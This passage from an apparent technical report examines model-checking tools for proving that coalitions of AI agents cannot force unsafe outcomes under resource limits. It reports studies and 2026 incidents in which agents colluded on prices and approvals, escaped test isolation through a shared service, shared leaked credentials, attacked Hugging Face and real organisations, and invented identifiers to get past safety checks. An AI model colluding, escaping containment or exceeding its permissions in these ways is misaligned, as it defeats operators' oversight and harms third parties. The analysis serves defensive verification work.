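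In all the completed tests, the agents had a strategy, and the search could stop as soon as it found one. To prove that agents cannot force an outcome, a program has to rule out every strategy, which may require searching far more of the model. The published results are therefore weak evidence of how much time STV+FLY would save on safety proofs.

NatSTV looks for natural strategies. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, it handled a simple voting model with up to five voters but could not build the six-voter model within two hours. Any strategy it finds is correct, so it can show that a coalition is dangerous. It may miss some strategies, though, so finding none does not prove that the coalition is safe.

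PSTV, which Kamiński and colleagues presented at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, checks probabilistic ATL with partial information. They know of no other tool that does this. It solved a voting model with 66,855 states in about nine minutes. On a more detailed model with 1.7 million states, it checked an ordinary ATL formula in 80 seconds but did not finish the probabilistic version within three hours. PSTV considers only strategies without random choices, so it would miss an agent that wins by choosing actions at random.

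### PRISM-games and ATL\*AS

PRISM is a model checker for systems that behave randomly, and its extension PRISM-games handles several players with different goals (*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, 2025). The user writes the model in PRISM's own language. The logic used by PRISM-games, rPATL, limits expected costs rather than the cost of each run. Kamiński and colleagues classify PRISM-games as a tool for players with full information.

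ATL\*AS, the program from the counter experiment, reads a subset of the MCMAS input language and checks all of ATL\*. It has no special treatment of budgets, but its developers modelled one by storing the remaining amount in the state. In their model, an attacker moves among five servers while two defenders share a budget for monitoring and repairs. The developers used binary search over budgets from 1 to 20 to find the smallest that lets the defenders ensure that a particular server does not stay compromised at the end of ten steps. Binary search works here because a larger budget never removes an ability. The smallest sufficient budget was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders used to judge a server suspicious.

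The number of states does not reliably predict running time. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also tested a version of MCMAS for a richer logic on a scheduling problem with only 257 states. This version took almost 17 hours, while ATL\*AS took 21 seconds.

### Formulas, models and plans from language models

Two research groups connected language models to VITAMIN in June 2026. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) trained small models to translate English sentences into ATL and ATL\* formulas. The best model produced formulas with the right meaning in 84% of cases, close to the 86% for the strongest commercial model they tested.

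About one formula in six was therefore wrong. Some sentences also have more than one correct translation. For example, "The agents cannot leak the file" may mean that neither agent can leak it alone (¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F leak ∧ ¬⟨⟨2⟩⟩F leak) or that they cannot leak it together (¬⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F leak). Only the second reading rules out collusion. The training data include such ambiguous sentences and give both formulas as correct, so a person still has to choose the intended one.

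Language models can also write the system model. *PAT-Agent* (2025) presents a program that drafts a model from a description, runs a model checker and repairs the draft until it passes. The program produced a passing model in all 40 test tasks. But a repair can make a draft pass by removing an action that the real agents can take. More generally, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that machine-written specifications are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning, and that a proof about a wrong model gives false assurance.

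Proposing strategies is a safer task for language models, because a model checker can test each one. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model Qwen3-32B propose natural strategies and accepted only those that VITAMIN confirmed. The combination gave the right outcome in 92% of 1,411 test cases. It handled a model with 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents in about 200 seconds.

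In the same paper, NatSTV times out at 14 states. This is hard to reconcile with its developers' results for the voting model with five voters, since PSTV's version of that model has more than 60,000 states, so the two sets of tests probably differ in more than size.

For safety, this method is mainly a quick way to find dangerous plans. If the language model finds none, that does not prove that none exists. In 72 of the 113 errors, the model failed to produce a plan although plain ATL had not ruled one out. Only the plain ATL check, which runs alongside the language model and does not depend on it, can establish that no plan exists.

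### Combinations that no tool covers

The table shows which features each tool supports, according to its published descriptions. A dash means the feature does not apply because the tool has no hard budgets.

| Tool | Budgets | Production of resources | Several resources | Partial information | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS with one-resource RB±ATL (2015) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
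| MCMAS with RB-ATL (2015) | Yes | No | Yes, in the logic | No | No |
| VITAMIN (2026) | Yes | No | Yes, in RB-ATL | No | No |
| STV+FLY (2024) and NatSTV (2025) | No | – | – | Yes | No |
| PSTV (2026) | No | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| PRISM-games | Expected costs only | – | – | No | Yes |
| ATL\*AS (2025) | Only as part of the state | Up to a ceiling | Yes, as part of the state | No | No |

None of these tools combines unlimited production with several resources, and none combines a built-in hard budget with either partial information or probability. The lack of support for partial information matters mainly for checks on guards.

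Any plain ATL checker can handle models with several resources that actions can produce as well as consume. The modeller stores the coalition's balances in the state, as with a defender's reserve, and sets a ceiling for each. A balance that reaches its ceiling becomes unlimited, so the model never understates the coalition's power. Joint actions that need more resources than the coalition has lead to a harmless dead end. If the coalition cannot force an unsafe outcome in this model, it cannot force one with its true balances either.

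In the earlier two-agent example, a ceiling of 5 gives each resource six levels, 0 to 4 and unlimited. The model then has 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 states, plus the dead end. Agent 1 starts with (2, 1), reaches the middle state with (4, 0) and lacks the resources for the last step, so the check proves that this budget is safe. With a ceiling of 4, the check would treat the four units as unlimited and raise a false alarm.

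A higher ceiling causes fewer false alarms but makes the model larger. A model with 1,000 states, two resources and a ceiling of 50 grows to 2.6 million states, which is within the range that ATL\*AS has handled. A third resource would raise the number to 133 million.

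## What is known about collusion and resource limits among AI agents

A model checker can rule out only plans that its model can represent. The modeller must decide which AI agents might act together, which actions they have and how much of each resource they can use. In experiments from 2026, agents built on language models coordinated without being told to, although the effect was weak in some settings. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Those agents had actions available to them that the designers had not expected.

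### Sellers that keep prices high

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, act as competing sellers. In each round, every agent set a price and then learned its own sales and profit and its rivals' prices. Each agent's only stated goal was to maximise its long-run profit, and the agents could not send messages. The researchers ran each setting ten times for up to 1,000 rounds, ending a run early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

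Two fully competing sellers in this market would charge about $1.47, and a single owner of both would charge about $1.92. Two agents settled on $1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price. When both were instructed to care only about the current round, they charged $1.47.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Settled on a price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $1.80 | 22% | Yes |
| Two, of which one cares only about the current round | $1.62 | 10% | Yes |
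| Two, of which one cannot see the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | Yes |
| Two, with models of different sizes | $1.78 | 21% | Yes |
| Three | $2.00 | 36% | Yes |
| Four | $1.63 | 11% | Yes |
| Five | $1.51 | 3% | No |
| One agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | No |

(Q-learning is an older method that learns by trial and error. Where prices did not settle, the table gives the average of the lowest price in the last round.)

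The five sellers never agreed on a price, so collusion failed in that sense. But the 3% price increase probably understates how far they were from full competition, because Keppo and colleagues measure every increase against $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. The competitive price should fall as sellers are added, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five if the demand settings stay the same. The sellers' prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels.

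A coalition in ATL follows one joint plan. These agents never discussed a plan, but treating them as a coalition is still the cautious choice, since a shared plan can only help them. Checking only groups of agents that can exchange messages would be a mistake, because seeing each other's prices was enough for the agents in this experiment to collude.

### Reviewers that approve unchecked work

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes another experiment, in which two agents broke a rule together. In the task, which Shi and colleagues designed, each agent checks a piece of Python code for bugs and then approves or rejects the other's work. An agent may approve only if it has seen the other's complete log. The logs have 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200 characters, so they have to reject to follow the rule. Each agent earns 10 points if its verdict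 matches the real quality of the work, and approving usually earns more points than rejecting. Nobody tells the agents to collude. Cahyono counts a round as collusive if both approve.

For each of three models, the study took 15 pairs whose members had approved each other's work twice, and then changed one thing at a time. The table gives the share of later rounds that were collusive.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
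|---|---|---|---|
| None, the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A notice says that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unchecked approval costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and a fresh agent replaces one of the pair | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

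The last row matches the level for pairs that never received a reward. These figures measure how long collusion lasts once it has begun. A comparison group in which both agents lost their memory but the reward continued is a better guide to how often it begins. In that group, 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs, all 15 DeepSeek pairs and 4 of 15 Gemini pairs had approved each other's work twice within five rounds. Shi and colleagues, whose results Cahyono cites, observed collusion in 94% of runs across ten models.

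The harm was limited because the agents were mostly approving sound work under a rule they could not satisfy. When Cahyono removed the length limit and planted faulty code, the agents that had colluded read the logs and approved the faulty code in 2 of 135 cases.

The results for replacements matter most for a cannot-force claim. Mutual approval needs both agents, so neither can force it alone, and a replacement that always rejects will prevent it. Without a reward, the replacements always rejected. With the reward, they rejected at first, but collusion returned within five rounds in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the replacement was a different model. The remaining agent still could not force mutual approval alone, but this offered no protection once the replacement began approving too. A reviewer that earns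 more by approving therefore belongs in the coalition that the operator checks.

### A private channel that changed little

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would collude if given the chance. Teams of agents divided up work, such as software tasks, to maximise the team's total score. The researchers gave two randomly chosen members a private channel without hinting at what to use it for. They tested 19 models and compared each run with one in which all the agents used the public channel.

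A language model read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. A second measure of collusion compared how close the pair and the other agents each came to the best rewards available to them.

With the private channel, the rating for collusive talk rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The pair's advantage over the others rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with no effect. The increase in collusive talk may have come from the extra room to talk that a second channel provides, rather than from secrecy.

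One model, GPT-4.1-mini, gained a significant advantage when Nakamura and colleagues increased the number of test cases from 10 to 50. They had picked this model because its first result was high, so the finding needs a fresh test.

Explicit instructions had a larger effect. Pairs instructed to maximise their joint reward gained an advantage in 15 of 19 models, compared with 11 of 19 without the instruction. Chance alone would produce a gain in about half. The rating for collusive talk rose by at least one point in 15 models with the instruction and in 2 without it.

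How well a coalition did also depended on who was in it. Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated hospital in which one agent distributes supplies to all departments. They told some coalitions to secretly increase their own reward without lowering the team's total. Coalitions that included the supply agent fell 0.02 to 0.08 short of their best possible reward on the study's scale, while those made up only of department agents fell 0.20 to 0.32 short. A game structure would lead us to expect this, since a coalition's power depends on its members' actions as well as their number.

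### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The largest known case arose unplanned in July 2026, while OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

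Nobody had told the agents to cooperate in this way. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. The agents carried this habit over to an unapproved channel.

Without a comparison group, we cannot say how much the agents gained by cooperating, but METR judges that they passed several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own task but would give the others information. They also divided the work, with a single coordinator sending about 10% of all assignments while it was active. But during the period METR examined, the group never found a general way to get passing scores on tasks it could not solve, which was its main aim.

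Impossible tasks played a large part, as in the code-review experiment. Of the 898 tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In both cases, agents broke the rules together when following them meant failing or earning less.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, whereas METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Their motive doesn't affect a claim that a coalition cannot force an unsafe outcome, but the number of agents does. An operator who had checked every group of three agents, or even every group of a hundred, would not have covered this larger group.

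### What limits an agent, and whether it can get more

Operators limit agents in several ways, and the limits differ in whether agents can get around them by working together.

| Resource | What enforces the limit | Can agents gain or share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A budget for each run | They cannot hand tokens over, but they can share the results |
| Money | Prepaid credits or an account balance | A person can add more, and an agent that sells things may bring in income |
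| Tool calls | Software that reviews a call before it runs | An agent can ask another to make the call |
| Time | The end of the run | They cannot transfer time, but their notes may outlast the run |
| Permissions | Credentials and network rules | They can copy credentials to each other |

Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI gave the agents in its tests various budgets of reasoning tokens, some far larger than its products allow. Agents with more tokens were more likely to join the message board, apparently because they had longer to explore their surroundings. A smaller budget may therefore reduce the risk, but this result does not show what budget would be safe.

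One agent cannot give another its unused tokens, but the agents on the message board found a way to use each other's budgets for the group. According to METR, some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and persuading them to spend it on risky experiments for the group. A pooled budget therefore describes such agents better than separate budgets do, unless the model with separate budgets also represents the messages.

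**Money** buys tokens, so limits on money and tokens overlap. METR used AI agents to analyse the incident and estimates that the agents used about $400,000 of credits over six days. OpenAI gave METR the credits for free and raised the limits on how fast METR could use them. The total and the rate are thus separate limits, and a person can lift either. Agents may also earn money. Keppo and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. Whether such an agent can spend what it earns depends on who controls the account.

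Lack of money does not always stop an agent. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an e-mail address. Anthropic reports that the model tried to find money to pay for a number, failed, and used a free e-mail service instead. A designer who assumed this step cost money would have overestimated the budget the agent needed.

**Tool calls** are requests to run a program or use a service. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional mode that uses a second model to review calls that need elevated permissions, and blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. OpenAI tried this reviewer on some of the July runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

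**Time** limits apply to each run, not to what the agents achieve together. Many runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. A week later, agents built on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services.

**Permissions** are the resource least like a budget, because an agent can share a password without losing it. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board, where every other agent could use them. It is better to model such access as a fact about the state than as an amount that agents use up.

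Tighter limits can also backfire. In the code-review experiment, the agents began to break the rule because of the 200-character limit, and they stopped when Cahyono removed it. In RB±ATL, a smaller budget never gives a coalition a new ability. The character limit gave the agents no new ability either, but it changed what they chose to do.

### Actions that the designers had not expected

In the 2026 incidents, a model built from the designers' description of the test environment would have left out actions the agents could take.

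| Company | What the designers assumed | What the agents could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each agent works in isolation | Exchange messages through a shared service for installing software |
| OpenAI | Network controls block direct internet access | Reach the internet through the same service |
| Anthropic | The test has no internet access | Use a connection that a configuration error had left open |
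| Anthropic | Every target is fictional | Break into the systems of real organisations |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of the runs, Claude gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this was untrue.

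Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and confirmed a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs with four models. Each run involved a single agent, so even a coalition of one can have more actions available than its designers think. Anthropic also corrected its explanation of why the models carried on. It first thought they had believed the targets were simulated, but now thinks they tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real and pursued their task recklessly.

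Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a test programme of a few thousand runs could easily have missed the problem, although checking the network connection would have revealed it at once. The OpenAI case was harder to foresee. OpenAI reports that agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the shared service, so no list of their permitted actions would have included those exploits.

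But in May, agents created the first message board without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had given many agents the same credentials for the shared service, which was enough to let them leave notes for each other.

A guard can also fail to act, as happened in the weeks that followed. After a security alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff found agents using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the service unavailable, and the investigation found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to exchange messages. A model of the system that was accurate when the tests resumed would have been out of date within about a day.

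## Certifying a limit on collusion in a deployed agent system

A certificate for a deployed system consists of a proof that a coalition cannot force an unsafe outcome in a model of the system, and a list of conditions that must hold for the model to remain accurate. The example below gives both for an invented company with 20 AI agents.

The agents maintain the company's software, and all have the same permissions. Each can spend up to $50 a day on a prepaid card. In their ordinary work, they copy customer records for testing programs, rent test servers outside the company, and buy permits that open the firewall for a single transfer. The company lets an agent hold only one of these three things at a time. The unsafe outcome is a leak of customer records to an outside server.

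### The model, the formula and the proof

Each agent is always in one of five local states: free, holding records, holding a server, holding a permit, or locked out.

| Local state | Action | Cost | Next local state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Copy the records | $40 | Holding records |
| Free | Rent a server | $50 | Holding a server |
| Free | Buy a permit | $30 | Holding a permit |
| Holding a server | Cancel it | −$20 (a refund) | Free |
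| Holding records or a permit | Give it up | $0 | Free |
| Holding a server | Send | $60 (transfer fee) | Depends on the others |
| Holding records or a permit | Send | $0 | Depends on the others |

Agents can also idle without using resources in every state, and a locked-out agent can do nothing else. The records leak if an agent with records, an agent with a server and an agent with a permit all choose "send" in the same step. If any of the three is missing, the company locks out every agent that sent. All agents start the day free.

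The company assumes that no more than three agents will collude. Three agents can pool $150, so the claim for each group A of three is

¬⟨⟨A^150⟩⟩F leak.

This model is small enough that the claim can be proved by hand. The coalition's total wealth is its money plus the purchase price of everything its members hold. Buying something leaves this total unchanged, cancelling a server lowers it by $30, and no action raises it, so it never exceeds $150. The coalition can force a leak only if its plan works even when the other 17 agents idle all day, so its own members must hold the records, the server and the permit. These cost $120 and sending costs another $60, so the coalition would need $180, which is more than it ever has.

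| Agents in the coalition | Pooled money | Minimal dangerous budget | Can it force a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | None | No |
| 2 | $100 | None | No |
| 3 | $150 | $180 | No |
| 4 | $200 | $180 | Yes, in two steps |

One or two agents cannot force a leak, however much money they have, because they cannot hold all three things. Three agents are $30 short, and this margin determines how large an error in the prices or caps can be before the certificate fails.

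The other 17 agents don't have to do anything to block the coalition, so they can't fail to block it by running out of resources, but they must not join in. Two colluding agents could still succeed if a third, honest agent happened to hold a server and sent at the right moment. If the colluders can persuade an agent to send, that agent counts as a member of the coalition.

### Counting the work

Without the shortcut worked out by hand, software would have to check coalitions one at a time. The 20 agents can form 1,350 coalitions of up to three members: 20 single agents, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Only the groups of three need checking, because adding agents to a coalition never takes away an ability.

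The number of states is a bigger problem. With five local states each, 20 agents have 5²⁰ joint states, about 9.5 × 10¹³. In the starting state alone, each agent has four actions, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹² joint actions. Yet the whole description fits in the table above. He and colleagues study this gap between listed and compact models.

In *STV+AGR*, Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga measured this kind of growth on a voting model with one coercer. The number of states grew by a factor of 23 with each added voter, from 529 with two voters to 12,167 with three and about 279,000 with four. The checker ran out of memory with four voters and could not build the model with five. Their remedy was assume-guarantee reasoning, which checks each member of a coalition against a simplified model of the agents around it. With this method, each added voter multiplied the number of states by only 7,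 and the five-voter check took at most 11 seconds. The method combines individual strategies into a joint one, so it can show that a team of guards has a working plan, but failing to find a plan this way would not prove that a coalition has none.

**Symmetry reduction** is more useful for the company because its agents are interchangeable. The model doesn't need to record which agent holds a server, only how many agents do. The number of ways to distribute 20 agents over five local states is

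C(20 + 5 − 1, 5 − 1) = C(24, 4) = 10,626.

These 10,626 states are enough for the test in which everyone colludes. For a coalition of three, the model must count colluders and outsiders separately, because a single count does not show which group the agent with the server belongs to. The three colluders can be distributed in C(7, 4) = 35 ways and the 17 outsiders in C(21, 4) = 5,985 ways, which gives 209,475 states. Counting actions by group also reduces the number of action combinations in the starting state from about 1.1 × 10¹² to 22,800.

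If the checker has no built-in support for budgets, the state must also include the coalition's balance. All prices are multiples of $10, so the balance has 16 possible values from $0 to $150, which brings the model to about 3.4 million states. ATL\*AS has handled a different model of roughly that size. Swapping any two agents leaves the model unchanged, so all 1,140 groups of three have the same answer and only one needs to be checked.

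The shortcut is valid only under certain conditions:

- All the agents have the same actions, at the same prices and with the same effects.
- What happens next depends on how many agents do something, not on which ones.
- The unsafe outcome does not refer to a particular agent.
- The coalition's budget is pooled. With private budgets, each agent's balance would be part of its local state.
- The check assumes full information. Agents that see different things are not interchangeable in a check that limits them to what they see.

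The agents' instructions and past conversations may differ, because the model describes what agents can do, not what they are inclined to do. But if one agent gets a password that the others lack, the shortcut can miss a dangerous group that includes it. When agents have a few different roles, the model can count each role separately. With 15 agents in one role and five in another, a group of three can include zero, one, two or three agents from the second role, so four checks cover all 1,140 groups.

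### Conditions outside the proof

The proof applies to the table of actions and the resources each one uses, so the company also has to make sure the table stays accurate and know when to withdraw the certificate.

| Condition | Test before deployment | Check at run time | What voids the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot alter the caps | Try to overspend, including with simultaneous payments | Compare each payment with the card issuer's records | A card that spends more than $50 in a day |
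| The list of actions is complete | Compare it with every password and network route; hire people to attack the system | Match every tool call and outgoing connection to an action in the model | One event that matches no action |
| There is no other source of money | Look for refunds, free trials and credits | Reconcile balances and watch for price changes | Income or price cuts that close the $30 gap |
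| The population is fixed | Try to start a new agent from inside the system | Count running agents and active cards | An agent that can create another |
| No more than three agents act together | Find out which agents share a model, instructions or memory | Look for shared files and unexplained messages | A fourth colluder, or copies counted as independent agents |

The card issuer should enforce the spending caps, because agents that maintain software might be able to change a limit stored in the company's own programs. Even an external limit can fail if two payments arrive together. If the issuer checks two $50 payments against the same $50 balance before deducting either, the agent can spend $100. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a way to find timing errors in systems of language-model agents by comparing recorded runs with a formal consistency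 rule. This comparison can reveal a faulty limit, but only after the agent has spent the money.

**Actions.** Listing every action an agent can take is much easier when it can do only a few kinds of things. If an agent can run any command on a computer, the list has to cover everything those commands can do, including exploiting unknown flaws, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

**Money.** A supplier can void the certificate without changing the company's system. Suppose the server firm raises its refund from $20 to $60, perhaps as a promotion. Three agents can then rent one server each, for $150 in total, and cancel all three in the second step to get $180 back. They buy what they need in the third step and send in the fourth.

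The spending cap resets daily, so agents have new money to spend each day. The proof covers one day, so the company has to delete all copied records, cancel the servers and withdraw the permits every night. If agents could keep these, three of them could spend $120 on the first day and use the next day's money to send.

Deliberately adding another identical agent does no harm here, since every group of three still has $150. But if agents can create new agents that each come with their own card, creating one is an action that produces $50, so a group of three can create a fourth and force a leak.

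**Copies.** This is the weakest condition in the example. Copies of one model with the same instructions are likely to respond in the same way to the same opportunity, so if three are willing to collude, the other 17 may be too. Assuming that the agents are interchangeable reduces the computation needed for the check, but it also makes the limit of three harder to defend. No calculation in the model supports that limit, and an attack can involve far more agents, as the Hugging Face attack did with about 700.

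If all 20 agents collude, they have $1,000. To make them safe by caps alone, the company would have to give each agent less than $9 a day, which is too little to buy a permit. It would be better to have a person issue the permits. Then no coalition, however large or rich, could force a leak as long as the person refuses and the agents cannot forge a permit.

Monitoring works only if it is faster than the attack. Four agents need just two steps to carry it out, so a nightly review of the accounts would come too late. When a condition fails, the company should stop issuing permits and cancel the existing ones, because nobody can send the records through the firewall without a permit. It should then run the check again with the corrected model.

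### What researchers have proved about language-model agents

Some of these conditions concern ordinary software, which can be formally verified. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a small program that passes a language model's chosen actions on to the outside world. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Their proof replaces the language model with a procedure that may return any action on a fixed list. The result therefore does not depend on the model's capabilities or goals, much as a cannot-force claim covers every plan.

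Moon and Varshney proved that the program lets an agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps, which is a simple resource limit. Dafny checked each part of the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The guarantee assumes that every effect an agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified program. The proof does not cover bugs in the operating system, direct network access, or the effects of simultaneous actions, so it would not rule out the double payment described above.

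Their experiments also produced an empty proof. Language models wrote the formal safety requirements from a template that had no field for one agent's sensitive action. A language model that could see the program's code left the nearest field blank. The resulting requirement applied to an empty list, so it was always true, and it passed all three automatic quality checks. Before trusting a claim that a coalition cannot force an unsafe outcome, an operator should confirm that the model of the system can represent that outcome. In the company's case, the check should report a leak when run with $180. If it still reports that no leak is possible, something is missing from the model.

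Other projects verify the agents' workflow. *Lean4Agent* (2026) models workflows in the proof assistant Lean and proves properties of them under stated assumptions before deployment. AgentProof, a system covered in the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, checks workflow graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. But it works only on workflows that designers fix in advance, and most deployed agents choose their next steps as they go.

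None of the 38 studies in that survey used ATL. Only two verified systems with several agents, and both combined the agents into a single machine, which loses the distinction between a coalition and its opponents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports a similar gap for negotiating agents, and instead checks their messages against fixed rules as they arrive. The logic and the tools exist, but these reviews found no one using them to certify a limit on what colluding language-model agents can do.

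*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) comes closest to certifying a limit on collusion. It represents a system as a set of capabilities and rules of the form "whoever has these capabilities can get that one". An algorithm starts with the capabilities that a coalition's members hold and applies the rules until nothing new appears. The coalition is safe if the final set contains no forbidden capability. The running time is roughly proportional to the size of the rules. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) applies the method to a telephone company, where a billing agent and a payment agent are each safe alone but unsafe together.

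Such combinations are dangerous because some rules need several capabilities at once. Spera found these dependencies in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks. But in this method, capabilities use no resources and never run out. In the 20-agent company, a single agent would appear able to collect the records, the server and the permit one after another, so the method would report a leak. The method is a good first test where permissions keep a system safe, but it can't confirm safety that depends on a budget.

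A certified system may also fail to do its job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes one study in which a safety layer blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They kept inventing customer identifiers to get past the checks. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because nobody has repeated the study. The company can also check that its agents can do their ordinary work within $50 a day.

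### Does undecidability rule out such certificates?

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no general method can tell whether an agent with access to a computer will ever run a dangerous program. Their proof uses an agent that runs a program p on some input and, if p stops, runs a dangerous program q. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether p stops, which no algorithm can do for every program.

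A cannot-force claim avoids this problem because it does not require predicting what the agent will do. The model allows the agent to run q at any time. If q can cause the unsafe outcome, the check raises an alarm. This alarm is false if p never stops. The operator gets a definite answer but also some false alarms.

The second difficulty is defining danger. Franco and Gershenson call a program dangerous if it computes the same thing as a known dangerous program, and no filter can recognise all such programs. Limiting how long the filter runs a program makes the question decidable, but then a program can escape detection by wasting time before it does harm. The company's certificate instead defines danger by an effect, so it doesn't matter which program sends the records, as long as every program has to go through the same firewall.

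With limits on an agent's memory, values and running time, Franco and Gershenson show that safety is decidable but PSPACE-complete. They also calculate how many questions a verifier needs if it can only observe what the agent would do in a given situation. If the agent's memory holds L entries with B + 1 possible values each, the number is at least

(B + 1)^L + L − 1.

With ten entries and ten values, this is 10,000,000,009. Their result is a strong argument against certifying agents by testing alone, but a weaker one against a certificate that treats the agents as unpredictable and relies on the limits around them. Their title therefore overstates the proofs, which do rule out a universal detector of dangerous programs.

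### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The company's certificate is a small example of an approach that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe AI system has a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which describes what is acceptable; and a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the example, these are the table of actions, the formula and the model checker. Under the proposal, the world model should cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, over-approximate them.

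Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that the world model is a weak point, because proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to put into such a system. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, but this did not prove that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

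Dickson also considers the proposal to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader objects in a comment on the essay that the proposals are narrower, because proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens does not require simulating the human body.

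Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software but doesn't think this can replace work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted in this way could not compete with generally capable AI.

Nora Ammann replied to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a world model does not have to be exact as long as every claim in it is true. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. A monitor can compare the model with what happens and switch to a simpler, trusted system if they differ. The guarantee can also cover only a short period. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the trusted system could still restore safety if it took over within the next two steps.

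A critic commenting on the reply called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations of this kind are feasible, and added that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. The second point is too strong, because the company's proof guarantees no leak if five conditions hold, and the monitor checks whether they do.

The first point matters most, and the answer depends on the system. The company's model describes prices, permissions and account balances, which people designed and can look up, so Dickson's argument about biology has little force here. But Ammann's temperature example does not cover the main danger, which is an action missing from the model, such as an unknown route through the firewall. The modeller can put bounds on an uncertain price, but could allow for a missing action only by assuming that agents might do anything, and then no safety claim would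 hold. Over-approximation therefore deals with known uncertainties, and the company must rely on monitoring and a second layer of isolation for unknown actions.

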